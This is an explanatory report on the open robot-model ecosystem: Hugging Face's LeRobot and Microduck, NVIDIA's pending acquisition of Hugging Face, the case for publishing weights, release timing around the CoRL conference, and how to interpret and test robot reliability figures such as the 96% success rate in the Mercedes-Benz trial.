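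LeRobot is a free software library that Hugging Face launched in 2024. Users can record demonstrations on a robot arm, save them in a standard format, train a model on them and run the trained model. The library works with an arm that hobbyists can build from 3D-printed parts and motors costing a little over $100. It also supports several companies' models, including one of NVIDIA's earlier GR00T models.

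The standard format lets one person's recordings help train another person's model. In 2025 Hugging Face trained SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, on about 10 million video frames that LeRobot users had uploaded, or about 93 hours at 30 frames a second. NVIDIA used about 250 times as much robot teleoperation for GR00T 2. Volunteers have made robot learning much cheaper to try, but they still have far less data than a large company.

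Hugging Face entered the hardware business in 2025, when it bought Pollen Robotics, a start-up in Bordeaux. Pollen already made Reachy 2, a two-armed research robot that cost about $70,000. Its next product, Reachy Mini, is a small desktop robot with a moving head and a camera, and it went on sale at $299. It is useful for learning to program a robot that sees and speaks, but it has no arms, so it can't pick anything up.

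Pollen's newest robot, Microduck, costs $399 and can pick things up with its beak. It is intended mainly for AI developers, according to Fried (2026) in *Hugging Face debuts Microduck, an adorable $399 waddling robot*. They can teach it through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many movements and training strengthens those that earn a higher score. Popa (2026), in *Hugging Face's Microduck is a $399 robot that roller skates*, writes that a developer can do this in simulation and then transfer the skill to the robot. Microduck is 25 centimetres tall, weighs less than 800 grams and can't lift much more than 100 grams, or about one sock. Developers have open access to its software but not to its hardware design.

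Advance orders passed $5 million in five days, according to *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026). That would be about 12,500 robots if nobody bought accessories. The first deliveries were due before Christmas 2026. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fried that today's best-selling robots had sold around 20,000 units and that selling 50,000 Microducks would be a great success.

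Deutscher writes that most of Hugging Face's revenue comes from cloud services, such as private versions of its website for companies, and computers where customers can run their models. The robots bring developers to the free software, and some of them may later pay for these services.

### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. The exact figure is probably a joke, since the hugging-face emoji is number 129,303 in Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to a share scheme meant to keep its employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automatic summary of NVIDIA's filing to the US securities regulator.

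NVIDIA does not own Hugging Face yet. On 4 December the companies still aimed to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 and still needed regulators' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*.

Robot sales can't explain the price NVIDIA has agreed to pay for Hugging Face, since even 50,000 Microducks would bring in only about $20 million, or 0.15% of it. The Information's *Hugging Face Is Making A Big Robotics Push* gives Hugging Face's central position in open AI as the main reason for the purchase and treats its "budding robot business" as an extra. According to Huang, more than 18 million people use the website and share more than 3 million models. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Deutscher that NVIDIA would be able to see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the technology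 press noticed.

Such information would be valuable in robotics. If thousands of developers started downloading a rival's world action model, NVIDIA could learn early that it needed to respond, and perhaps what kind of chip the model would need.

NVIDIA has made four promises about what will happen after the purchase. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks them, lists them as follows:

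- Hugging Face will stay open to the whole AI industry.
- People will still be able to upload and download the models and datasets they choose.
- The website will keep supporting other companies' chips.
- Nobody will have to use NVIDIA's chips to build on the website or run models through it.

The first three are in the securities filing, while the last comes from Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's founder. The first three probably carry more weight because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in a securities filing, although Huang made the last one on NVIDIA's official blog. None of the four limits what NVIDIA may learn from the website's data. NVIDIA could also keep all four and still favour its own chips, for example by making them the default or giving them better technical support. Inside the Suits proposes a stricter test, which is whether a model built for AMD or Intel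 chips still gets equal treatment a year after the deal closes.

NVIDIA announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member. Scribner (2026) reported for Axios, in *What we know about Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO*, that Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. EconoTimes reports that the board reinstated Huang on 23 November and that he returned to the job on 1 December. His return is less certain than his resignation, because EconoTimes is a small outlet and does not quote NVIDIA's announcement. Delangue has said the changes did not stop the purchase.

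The US Justice Department could still do so. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, summarises a Reuters report that officials are asking whether NVIDIA would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals. The questions accompany an investigation of NVIDIA that began under President Biden. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, adds that the department has examined NVIDIA's purchase of SchedMD, which makes open software for scheduling work on supercomputers. NVIDIA promised to keep that software open too. As 鲍 points out, an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing and need not lead to a lawsuit.

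The department's concern seems better founded for chips than for robot models. NVIDIA has little reason to drive other companies' open models off Hugging Face, because many of those models run on NVIDIA chips and increase demand for the chips. It has a much clearer reason to make rival chips less convenient. One reason to worry less is that model weights are ordinary files, which a developer can move to another website in an hour, but it is much harder to move 18 million users and the software built to load models from Hugging Face.

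### How separate the competitors are

Google DeepMind and NVIDIA both develop large robot models. Hugging Face mainly distributes models that others have developed, including NVIDIA's, and its own robot models are small. The purchase would add Hugging Face's website and LeRobot to NVIDIA's chips, simulator and models. NVIDIA, which gives its robot models away, would then also own the main place to get them, while Google DeepMind restricts access to its best robot model.

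US competition law requires NVIDIA and Hugging Face to keep operating independently until the deal closes, and regulators could still block it.

The competitors are also connected by investments. Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm took part in Hugging Face's last funding round, in 2023. If Google has kept its shares, it will receive some of NVIDIA's money. NVIDIA has also invested in Figure and Skild AI, and CapitalG, a fund owned by Google's parent company, led a $600 million funding round for Physical Intelligence in November 2025. These companies do compete for the same customers and researchers, but an investor with stakes in several of them can profit whichever one wins.

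### The other companies

Physical Intelligence and Skild AI are American start-ups that develop models for other companies' robots. Physical Intelligence has published several of its models. Skild AI keeps its model closed and charges businesses to use it. In January 2026, Skild AI raised about $1.4 billion at a valuation of more than $14 billion. To justify that valuation, it will need a model that is clearly better than the free models customers can download.

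Figure, Tesla and 1X each build a humanoid and the model that controls it. Each company can therefore design the hands, cameras and model to fit each other, and it keeps all the data its robots collect if its customers agree. However, it has to be good at building both the robot and the model. Figure began by selling to businesses, Tesla planned to use its Optimus humanoid in its own factories first, and 1X took orders for a home robot at $20,000. Outside developers can't run any of these companies' latest models on other robots.

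Unitree, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, makes its money by selling robots. Its G1 humanoid cost about $16,000 when it went on sale in 2024, and many buyers are laboratories that install their own software. For example, NVIDIA's GR00T 2 Turbo runs on a G1. Unitree has also published some of its own models, which makes sense because it profits when people find new uses for its robots. AgiBot, another Chinese humanoid maker, has published a large dataset and a model, while UBTech has focused on selling humanoids to factories.

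DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers of large language models, have reportedly entered robotics too. Both became known for publishing the weights of strong models. If they did the same with robot models, they would put more pressure on Skild AI than on Unitree, because Skild AI would have to compete with free models while Unitree could install them.

### How open weights spread

Physical Intelligence built π0.5 from PaliGemma, a small model for images and text whose weights Google had published. The company trained PaliGemma further on robot data and other examples, and published the resulting weights in September 2025. Hugging Face added π0.5 to LeRobot so that users could train it on recordings from their own robot arms. π0.5 competes with Google's own VLA, which is restricted.

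A compressed version of π0.5 is now in circulation as well. Compression usually means storing each parameter with fewer binary digits, or bits. The model has roughly 3.3 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each they take up

3.3 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 6.6 gigabytes

At 4 bits each, the parameters would take up about 1.65 gigabytes. This is still too much for Microduck, which has 1 gigabyte of working memory, but it would fit on many cheap computers. The saving comes from rounding each parameter. If a parameter is 0.437 and the nearest value that 4 bits can represent is 0.4, the compressed model uses 0.4.

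Each rounding error is small, but billions of them together can change the movements that the model outputs. A target of 41 degrees might become 40.7. That difference may not matter when a robot picks up a sock, but it may ruin an attempt to plug in a cable. The original model's success rate is therefore a fairly poor guide to how well a compressed copy works, and someone has to test the copy on the same tasks to find out. Further training can change a model much more than compression does.

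If Physical Intelligence finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't locate every copy or make anyone install the corrected version. It is also difficult to determine who is legally responsible for an altered copy.

### Should developers publish their weights?

Huang argues that open weights let companies, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training every model from scratch, and that they stop a few companies from controlling it. His company, NVIDIA, profits when more people run models, so he has a financial interest in the argument. But the argument is strong in robotics, where collecting data is expensive. A small factory could never record enough data to train its own model, but it could adapt a published one using a few recorded demonstrations. It could also keep using the model if the developer went bankrupt or raised its prices, and it wouldn't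 have to send video of its production line to anyone.

Publishing a model's weights also lets outsiders check the developer's results. A university with the same kind of robot could measure GR00T 2's average success rate on tasks without demonstrations, a figure NVIDIA's announcement left out. Only Google DeepMind's partners and testers could run that test on Gemini Robotics 2.5.

The case against publishing a model is that it can't be undone. Google DeepMind can refuse a customer who wants to put a VLA on an armed robot, and it can cut off a tester who ignores its safety rules. A licence can forbid the same things, but it mostly restrains companies that a court can find and does little to stop an anonymous person who has downloaded the model. Users can also train the model a little further to remove any safeguards the developer trained into it.

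Defenders of open release can argue that a robot model is harder to misuse than a language model because the user needs a robot. This is a good argument today, but falling robot prices are weakening it. They can also say that a VLA may have few safeguards to remove, because much of the checking of whether an instruction is sensible can happen in a separate reasoning model, which a user can leave out.

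Publishing a model probably helps people find more of its faults, but central control makes it easier to fix them. If a researcher discovers that a published model swings an arm too fast when a camera is blocked, everyone can learn about the fault, including people whose robots still have it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct such a fault for all users in one evening.

Open distribution also poses a security risk because so many people get their models from one website. An attacker who altered a popular robot model on Hugging Face could affect every robot whose owner downloaded it. Such an attack is plausible, since OpenAI has already breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Fried. Developers can reduce the risk by digitally signing their files, so that a user's software rejects an altered copy.

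For current models, publishing the weights seems easier to justify than withholding them. Researchers and small companies gain a lot from using and testing the models, while a person who wants to hurt someone gains little from a robot that still fumbles simple tasks. Withholding would become easier to justify if a robot costing a few thousand dollars could reliably carry out almost any physical instruction. Developers might then keep their newest weights private until outside testers had examined them, although this would achieve much less if even one competitor published an equally good model.

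## Whether rivals set the timing of releases

A developer that holds a model back for outside testing risks letting a rival release first. Companies rarely explain why they chose a particular release date, so how much this risk affects timing is hard to judge. In November 2026 NVIDIA and Google DeepMind announced new robot models a day apart, but a shared conference explains the timing better than a race does.

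### From a video to a working robot

News reports often confuse five events. A demonstration video shows that a robot did a task at least once, perhaps after many failed takes or with a person at the controls. An announcement adds a name and usually some test results, but the model may still be unavailable outside the company. In a restricted release, chosen partners or testers get the model. In a public release, anyone who accepts the terms can use it, through the developer's servers or by downloading the weights. Deployment comes last, when the robot does regular work for its owner.

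A model can skip some of these. Figure could deploy thousands of humanoids without letting outsiders run its model, and thousands of people could download an open model that no business uses.

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026 and began a restricted release to robotics partners the same day. The trial at Mercedes-Benz is a proof of concept, a limited test at a real site to see whether a robot can do the task at all. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind has not disclosed how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the production line ran.

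GR00T 2 is at a similar stage, although NVIDIA calls it open. A few companies already had access when NVIDIA announced it on 9 November. According to Docca, Nexuni was testing it for handling laundry, Siemens was evaluating it, and Foxconn was applying it to server manufacturing. "Applying" might mean deployment, but Docca gives no number of robots. NVIDIA promised the weights for December but did not name a licence (Maldonado, 2026, *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*). On 1 December NVIDIA again listed GR00T 2 among its open models, but that is of little use to developers until the weights are online.

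### The releases since March 2025

The table gives a selection of major releases. Xiaomi, which appears once, is a Chinese maker of phones and cars.

| Date | Developer | Model | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | AgiBot | GO-1 | Announcement |
| 12 March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics | Restricted release |
| 18 March 2025 | NVIDIA | GR00T N1 | Public release |
| 22 April 2025 | Physical Intelligence | π0.5 | Announcement (weights in September) |
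| May 2025 | NVIDIA | GR00T N1.5 | Announcement (weights within weeks) |
| 24 June 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics On-Device | Restricted release |
| September 2025 | Unitree | UnifoLM-WMA-0 | Public release |
| 25 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Restricted release of the VLA, public release of the reasoning model |
| 29 September 2025 | NVIDIA | GR00T N1.6 | Announcement (weights around the end of the year) |
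| November 2025 | Physical Intelligence | π*0.6 | Announcement |
| February 2026 | Xiaomi | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Public release |
| Spring 2026 | NVIDIA | GR00T N1.7 | Public release |
| 30 July 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics 2 | Restricted release of the VLA, public release of the reasoning model |
| 9 November 2026 | NVIDIA | GR00T 2 | Announcement (weights promised for December) |
| 10 November 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Restricted release |

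The gaps between the four numbered versions of Gemini Robotics are 197, 308 and 103 days. Three gaps are too few to show that competition has made Google hurry, even though the last is a third as long as the one before. The average gap is 203 days, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from about −50 to about 460 days, a range so wide that it includes negative gaps, which are impossible.

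The apparent speed-up also depends on which releases count. The On-Device model splits the first gap into 104 and 93 days. Google's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* introduced another reasoning model between versions 1.5 and 2, which splits the second gap too. If both count, Google's releases came 122 days apart on average, and the final gap of 103 days looks ordinary.

The table offers better evidence about access than about speed. NVIDIA, Physical Intelligence, Unitree and Xiaomi all published weights during this period, while Google DeepMind restricted access to each of its VLAs. With version 1.5, it opened the reasoning model to developers but gave the VLA only to selected partners. It did the same with version 2 (Google DeepMind, 2026), though it had more than 100 trusted testers by then, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Rivals may have influenced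 when Google releases its VLAs, but they haven't yet led it to release them to everyone.

### Two announcements in 25 hours

NVIDIA published its post about GR00T 2 at 14:00 UTC on 9 November. Google DeepMind published its post about Gemini Robotics 2.5 at 15:00 UTC the next day.

Google can't have developed Gemini Robotics 2.5 in response to NVIDIA's announcement, because nobody can train a robot model, test it on more than 200 real tasks and arrange a trial on a car maker's production lines in 25 hours. At most, the announcement led Google to publish its own finished announcement sooner than planned. Google might also have guessed NVIDIA's date in advance, since NVIDIA's *CoRL 2026* (2026) advertised GR00T demonstrations at the company's conference booth.

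That conference was the annual Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), held in Austin from 9 to 12 November. CoRL (2026) published its key dates on 25 January, so both companies had more than nine months to plan for it. They also had a reason to save something new for the conference, because CoRL's *Call for Demos* (2026), which had a proposal deadline of 11 September, gave preference to work that nobody had shown at another event.

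The pattern was the same the previous year. CoRL 2025 ran in Seoul from 27 September to 2 October, alongside a conference on humanoids, and NVIDIA (2025) gave a keynote. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 1.5 two days before the event began. Google DeepMind's *CoRL & Humanoids 2025* (2025) lists three presentations on the new models, and the company was one of the event's top sponsors. In 2026 the conference moved to November, and so did both companies' autumn announcements.

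A rough calculation suggests that this is more than luck. Take a window from three days before each conference until its end, which comes to 16 days out of about 640 since March 2025. A release on a random day would land in the window 2.5% of the time. The chance that at least two of four releases would do so is about

6 × 0.025² ≈ 0.4%

This exaggerates the case somewhat, because anyone who has seen the dates can easily choose a time window that supports it. It also can't rule out a response to NVIDIA, which made announcements at both conferences.

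A third explanation is that the model was ready. Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest general models, came out in late September, and Google DeepMind says it accelerated the robotics work (Dotson, 2026, *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*). This could explain why Google had a new VLA by November, but not why it chose the 10th. Releases can also coincide by chance. As 易玉琴 notes, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the same day that NVIDIA announced GR00T 2, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to plan around a robotics conference.

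Internal records could settle the question. Google presumably had to agree on wording with Mercedes-Benz and Apptronik, whose chief executive supplied a statement for the launch. If those messages show that Google fixed the date in early autumn, the conference probably determined it. If Google moved the date after learning of NVIDIA's plans, it was responding to a rival. Outsiders will have to wait for a case where only one of these causes is present, such as NVIDIA announcing a major model in a month without a conference. If Google followed within days, and did so more than once, rivalry would be the better explanation.

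For now, CoRL is the best explanation for why Google chose that week, but nobody outside the company knows why it chose that day. Google did not release its other two numbered versions close to the dates of CoRL. It released the first Gemini Robotics six days before NVIDIA released GR00T N1 at GTC, NVIDIA's own conference. NVIDIA had set the dates of GTC long before, so Google may have wanted to go first. There is less evidence that NVIDIA times its releases in response to Google, because it usually announces robot products at events it has planned months ahead, such as GTC Berlin, where it presented its latest reference humanoid on 21 October 2026.

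### Why a company would want to be early

Data from robots at work may be the strongest reason. A robot working two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year would work 4,000 hours, so six robots would record about as much in a year as the 23,500 hours of teleoperation that NVIDIA used for GR00T 2. If the developer lost $20,000 a year on each robot, each recorded hour would cost it $5, much less than an American teleoperator's hourly wage.

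Most of these recordings would show the same bracket going into the same rack, so recordings of failures are more useful to the developer. A robot that tries to place one part a minute and fails 4% of the time produces 9,600 recorded failures a year, compared with 240 if it fails 0.1% of the time. The developer therefore learns most from a robot that is not very good yet, while the customer wants to wait for a better one. A developer can ease this conflict by charging less, supplying staff to rescue the robot, or choosing tasks where failures have minor consequences.

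Google DeepMind is pursuing such data without building robots itself. In March 2026 it formed a partnership with Agile Robots, a German robot maker (Wessling and Demaitre, 2026, *Agile Robots to deploy Google DeepMind foundation models on its humanoid*). The partners intend to collect data from robots at work and use it to improve Google DeepMind's models, according to Automation World's *Google DeepMind and Agile Robotics Combine Robotics Platforms* (2026).

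It is less clear that an early lead in data would last. It would last only if more data made the robots noticeably better, better robots brought in more customers, and those customers shared their recordings. GR00T 2 casts doubt on the need for robot data, because NVIDIA trained it mostly on video of people. If such video can replace most robot data, a company with few robots in factories can keep up. But video of people doesn't include a robot's own mistakes or the commands that led to them, and these may matter most for raising reliability from 95% to 99.9%.

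Developers have another reason to release early, which is that customers find it hard to switch models. Once a plant has approved a robot with one model, changing the model means repeating trials and retraining staff, so a slightly better model that arrives a year later may not be worth the trouble. Rojas (2026) reports in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* that NVIDIA's October tools are meant to draw more industrial robot makers into one set of software.

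Start-ups also have to show investors progress before the money from their last funding round runs out. A good video may be enough, so this pressure probably brings forward videos and announcements more than deployments.

Companies also compete for a small number of researchers. Google DeepMind had recruiters at its CoRL 2025 booth for three days, within a week of launching Gemini Robotics 1.5. A new model gives candidates a reason to stop and talk, so recruiting is another way a conference can influence a release date.

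Governments also add pressure. In 2023, China's industry ministry set a goal of mass-producing humanoid robots by 2025, and Chinese local governments have since helped fund centres where people teleoperate robots to collect data. In the United States, NVIDIA presented its December models as a way to "advance U.S. technology leadership".

### What slows them down

Google needs other companies' robots, and politics could make them harder to get. According to The Next Web, the American government has taken steps to stop new sales of Chinese-made robots, citing security, and Chinese factories build many of the robots that Google's models could control. A ban wouldn't stop anyone from publishing model weights, but American laboratories would have fewer cheap robots to test them on.

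The cost of each robot also limits deployment. A simple estimate is

years to pay back = price ÷ (yearly value of the work − yearly running costs)

Take a $100,000 humanoid that works 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, in a job where labour costs $30 an hour. Its work is worth $60,000 a year. With $10,000 in running costs, it pays for itself in two years. If one worker has to watch every four robots, that adds $30,000 a year per robot, and the payback time rises to five years. At a quarter of a person's speed, the watched robot never pays for itself. (These numbers are illustrative.)

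Current robots are often slow. According to The Next Web, robots running Gemini Robotics 2 paused to work out moves that people make without thinking. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, called true dexterity a distant goal. Version 2.5 is only 20% to 30% faster, so a robot that worked at a quarter of a person's speed would still work at less than half.

A trial that goes badly can delay deployment by months, because the developer has to collect new examples, retrain the model and persuade the customer to try again. Even after a good trial, the customer still has to approve the robot for regular work. Google DeepMind has not published the figures for Mercedes-Benz that a car plant manager would want, especially those showing whether the robot kept up with the production line.

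Rivalry should have the most influence on early events, such as videos and model announcements, because a company can choose when to release them. It can't deploy a robot until a customer agrees, and the customer has little reason to care which developer was first.

### Targets and forecasts

Companies' own targets have a mixed record.

| Company | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | January 2025: several thousand Optimus humanoids that year | In January 2026 Tesla said Optimus was still in research and development and did no significant work in its factories |
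| 1X | March 2025: tests in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of the year | In October 2025 it began taking orders for delivery in 2026 |
| AgiBot | 2025: 3,000 to 5,000 robots that year | It made about 4,000 |
| Figure | Early 2025: up to 100,000 robots over four years | Not due until 2029 |

AgiBot met its target, but it only had to make robots. Tesla and 1X needed robots that were useful in a factory or a home, which is much harder. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in January 2026 that Tesla would probably sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. Given Tesla's record, sales are likely to start later than that.

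Researchers' forecasts are vaguer. In November 2026, Rachman and colleagues quoted Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years. Tan said that in 2023 he would have answered "Probably not in my lifetime", and in 2024 "Maybe 10 years". After that large change, his expected date has barely moved, since his 2024 answer implied 2034 and his new range is 2031 to 2036. Rachman and colleagues conclude that robots will arrive by 2036 at the latest, which treats a rough guess as a guarantee. Tan also works for a company that would profit if customers believed him.

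Rodney Brooks, who doubts that video can teach dexterity, predicted in 2025 that there would be plenty of humanoids in 15 years. He expected many to have wheels and look little like people, but thought makers would still call them humanoids. His forecast is compatible with Tan's, since wheeled robots with two grippers could be common in daily life without having skilled hands. Rachman and colleagues rightly describe claims that billions of robots will populate the world in coming decades as "wildly speculative".

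The Chinese government has worried that companies are building too many robots too soon. On 27 November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. China then had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li said the country had to prevent very similar robots from flooding the market and squeezing out research.

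The warning did not slow sales. Counterpoint Research counted about twice as many humanoid shipments in the first nine months of 2026 as IDC did for all of 2025. But rising sales do not rule out a bubble, and most humanoids still go to entertainment, research and data collection rather than to factories. A laboratory may need only one batch of robots to collect its data, and a theme park may lose interest in a dancing humanoid. Repeat orders from factories would be much better evidence of lasting demand than another record year of shipments.

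## How reliable a robot must be before it can be deployed

A factory will order more robots only if the first one works day after day with little help. Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate in its trial at Mercedes-Benz. That rate would be impressive in a laboratory but could mean a failure every few minutes on a production line. Whether it is good enough depends on what counts as one attempt and how serious each failure is.

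### What reliability means

Reliability is the probability that a robot does a specified task to a specified standard without human help, under given conditions and for a given time or number of attempts. For the bracket bench, a reliability claim might be that the robot has a 99% chance of working through an eight-hour shift without human help, with six types of bracket and normal lighting.

Capability is a much weaker property than reliability, because a robot that ties a bow once in fifty attempts is capable of tying one. An average success rate is more informative, but it can hide large differences between tasks. In the laboratory, Gemini Robotics 2.5 served pastries with tongs in every attempt but folded trousers in only 40% of attempts, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Reporting only the 70% average for these two tasks would hide that difference.

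An average also leaves out the pattern of failures. Suppose one robot drops one bracket in 25 at random, while another fails only on a shiny type that makes up 4% of the brackets. Both succeed 96% of the time, but the plant could give the shiny brackets to a worker and start using the second robot right away. Rachman and colleagues treat predictability as the core of reliability because people have to know what a robot will do before they can use it.

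Safety has to be judged separately from reliability, since even a robot that freezes ten times an hour may never hurt anyone. A robot that fills every rack perfectly could still hit a worker who leans over the bench. Google DeepMind designs its models to stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A success rate for placing brackets doesn't show whether the robot will stop for a person.

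### The Mercedes-Benz trial

The trial took place on working production lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, took loose metal brackets from randomly filled bins and put them into trays in the order the cars coming down the line would need them. Abel (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* that the industry calls this job kitting. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the work, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

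A robot can fail at kitting by dropping a bracket or by putting the wrong one in a slot. The second failure is usually worse, because it may go unnoticed until a worker further down the line reaches for the part. Google's 96% figure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

According to Monitor's *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026), Google did not disclose the trial's length, its pace, the number of attempts, how often people had to help the robots, or how the robots compared with human workers. Abel's account, from two weeks after the announcement, doesn't include these figures either.

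The 96% success rate is a more precise estimate if it comes from more attempts. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 80% to almost 100%. If it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 95% to 97%.

The missing count of interventions could matter even more. If a worker freed a jammed bracket and the robot then finished the tray, Google might have counted the tray as a success. With enough such help, a fairly poor robot could score 96%.

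According to 凤凰网, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of further training improved the model's performance a lot, and that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. But even a slight fall can greatly increase failures. If the robot had succeeded 98% of the time before the move, a drop to 96% would have doubled its failure rate.

All three companies benefit from a good result. Google has invested in Apptronik, and Mercedes-Benz agreed to invest a sum in the low tens of millions after trying out the earlier Apollo for about a year at Kecskemét and Berlin, according to heise's *Humanoid robots*. These interests are a reason to want the details behind the 96%, though they don't make it wrong. Mercedes-Benz agreed in March 2024 to pilot Apollo (RoboticsTomorrow, 2024), and more than two and a half years later the collaboration is still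 at the proof-of-concept stage.

### The same percentage in different units

News reports give 96% as the success rate for the task, but they don't explain whether a task is one bracket or a whole tray. To see how much this matters, suppose that a robot picks two brackets a minute and that each tray holds ten. (Both numbers are made up.)

If the robot succeeds at 96% of picks, then in 500 picks, a little over four hours of work, the expected number of failures is

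500 × 0.04 = 20

If failures are independent of each other, the chance that a whole tray is right is

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 66%

About 33 of the 50 trays would be right and 17 would contain at least one mistake. If 96% is instead the success rate for whole trays, two of the 50 would be wrong, and the robot would succeed at about 99.6% of individual picks.

Failures may not be independent. If they cluster, for example because low sun dazzles the cameras for ten minutes each evening, more trays will be perfect and a few will be very bad. With a 96% success rate per pick, the share of perfect trays could be anywhere from 60%, if no tray has more than one failure, to 96%, if every bad tray is wrong in all ten slots.

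A plant manager would probably rather know how often a robot fails per hour. At 120 picks an hour, a 4% failure rate means 4.8 failures an hour, or one every 12 or 13 minutes. But this measure makes slow robots look good, because a robot with the same failure rate working at a quarter of the speed fails only 1.2 times an hour. Conversely, Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day.

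Interventions determine how many people are needed to look after the robots. If a worker has to fix each of those 4.8 failures and each fix takes two minutes, one robot takes 9.6 minutes of the worker's time every hour. One worker could look after six robots at most, and fewer in practice because two robots will sometimes fail at once. The developer also has to decide what counts as an intervention. The first Apollo ran for four hours on a battery, according to Monitor, so an eight-hour shift would include at least one battery change, which a developer could reasonably count or leave out.

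### Catching failures before they matter

A robot that notices a failed pick can try again. If it succeeds at a share *p* of picks, notices a share *d* of its failures and gets one retry for each, its final success rate is

p + (1 − p) × d × p

The table applies this to a robot with a 96% success rate per pick, again assuming independent failures.

| Share of failures noticed | Final success rate per pick | Expected failures in 500 picks | Perfect trays of ten |
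|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 20 | 66% |
| Half | 97.9% | 10.4 | 81% |
| Four-fifths | 99.1% | 4.6 | 91% |
| All | 99.8% | 0.8 | 98% |

Checking its work can therefore remove most of a robot's failures without improving its dexterity. If the robot detects every failure, it can also call a worker when a retry doesn't work, so no bad tray leaves the bench without warning. If it detects only four-fifths of its failures, about four in 500 picks go undetected and reach the cars.

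The check can also reject good placements. If it rejects 5% of them, it will raise 24 false alarms in 500 picks while catching 16 real failures. Each false alarm wastes time, and a robot that removes a correctly placed bracket to try again may drop it.

Retrying also helps less than the formula suggests when the same problem causes both attempts to fail. Glare that hides a slot from the cameras may also hide the mistake, so a model that uses the same cameras to check its work will miss some of its worst failures. ER 2 still misjudges how far a task has progressed in more than two frames out of five. For a job like kitting, a plant could add a cheap check that doesn't depend on the robot's model being right, such as a scale under the tray or a fixed camera that compares the finished tray with the order.

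The 96% success rate in the Mercedes-Benz trial may already include retries, because Gemini Robotics ER was tracking the work. If it does, the remaining 4% are failures that the system missed or couldn't fix, and those are much harder to remove. The table therefore doesn't show that retries would raise the rate to 99.8%.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

There is no single threshold, but a plant can work out its own. For one kind of failure at a time, a robot pays for itself as long as

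failure rate < saving per attempt ÷ cost of a failure

Suppose the robot saves 5 cents per bracket compared with a worker. A failure that it detects and reports takes two minutes of a worker's time, or $1 at $30 an hour. The plant can then accept such failures on up to 5% of brackets, so a 96% success rate is just good enough. But if a wrong bracket that nobody notices costs $500 in delay and rework, the plant can accept only one such error in 10,000 brackets.

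A robot that fails at 4% of picks would be at 400 times that limit if none of the failures were caught. A check that caught 99% of them would still miss four failures in every 10,000 picks, which is four times the limit.

Abel argues that a 4% failure rate is serious on a car line because a human worker does the same job practically without errors. Abel is probably right about the workers, but gives no figure for how often they put a bracket in the wrong slot. Google would have to measure that on the same line to make a fair comparison. However, matching people isn't always the right standard. A robot that fails more often than a worker may still be worth using if it reports its failures and they are cheap to fix. A robot that hands out pills may have to be better than a tired nurse before a hospital will trust it. Rachman and colleagues point out that an error rate that is costly in a factory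 could be deadly in a hospital.

### How much testing a claim needs

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 picks takes a lot of picks. If its true failure rate is *q*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

If a robot fails with probability *q* on each independent trial, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is about e^(−*qn*), which falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3. So if a robot has no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the robot needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

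At two picks a minute, that takes 250 hours, or about a month of eight-hour shifts. This is feasible, but someone also has to inspect all 3,000 trays by a method more accurate than the robot's own, because the purpose is to find the failures that the robot misses.

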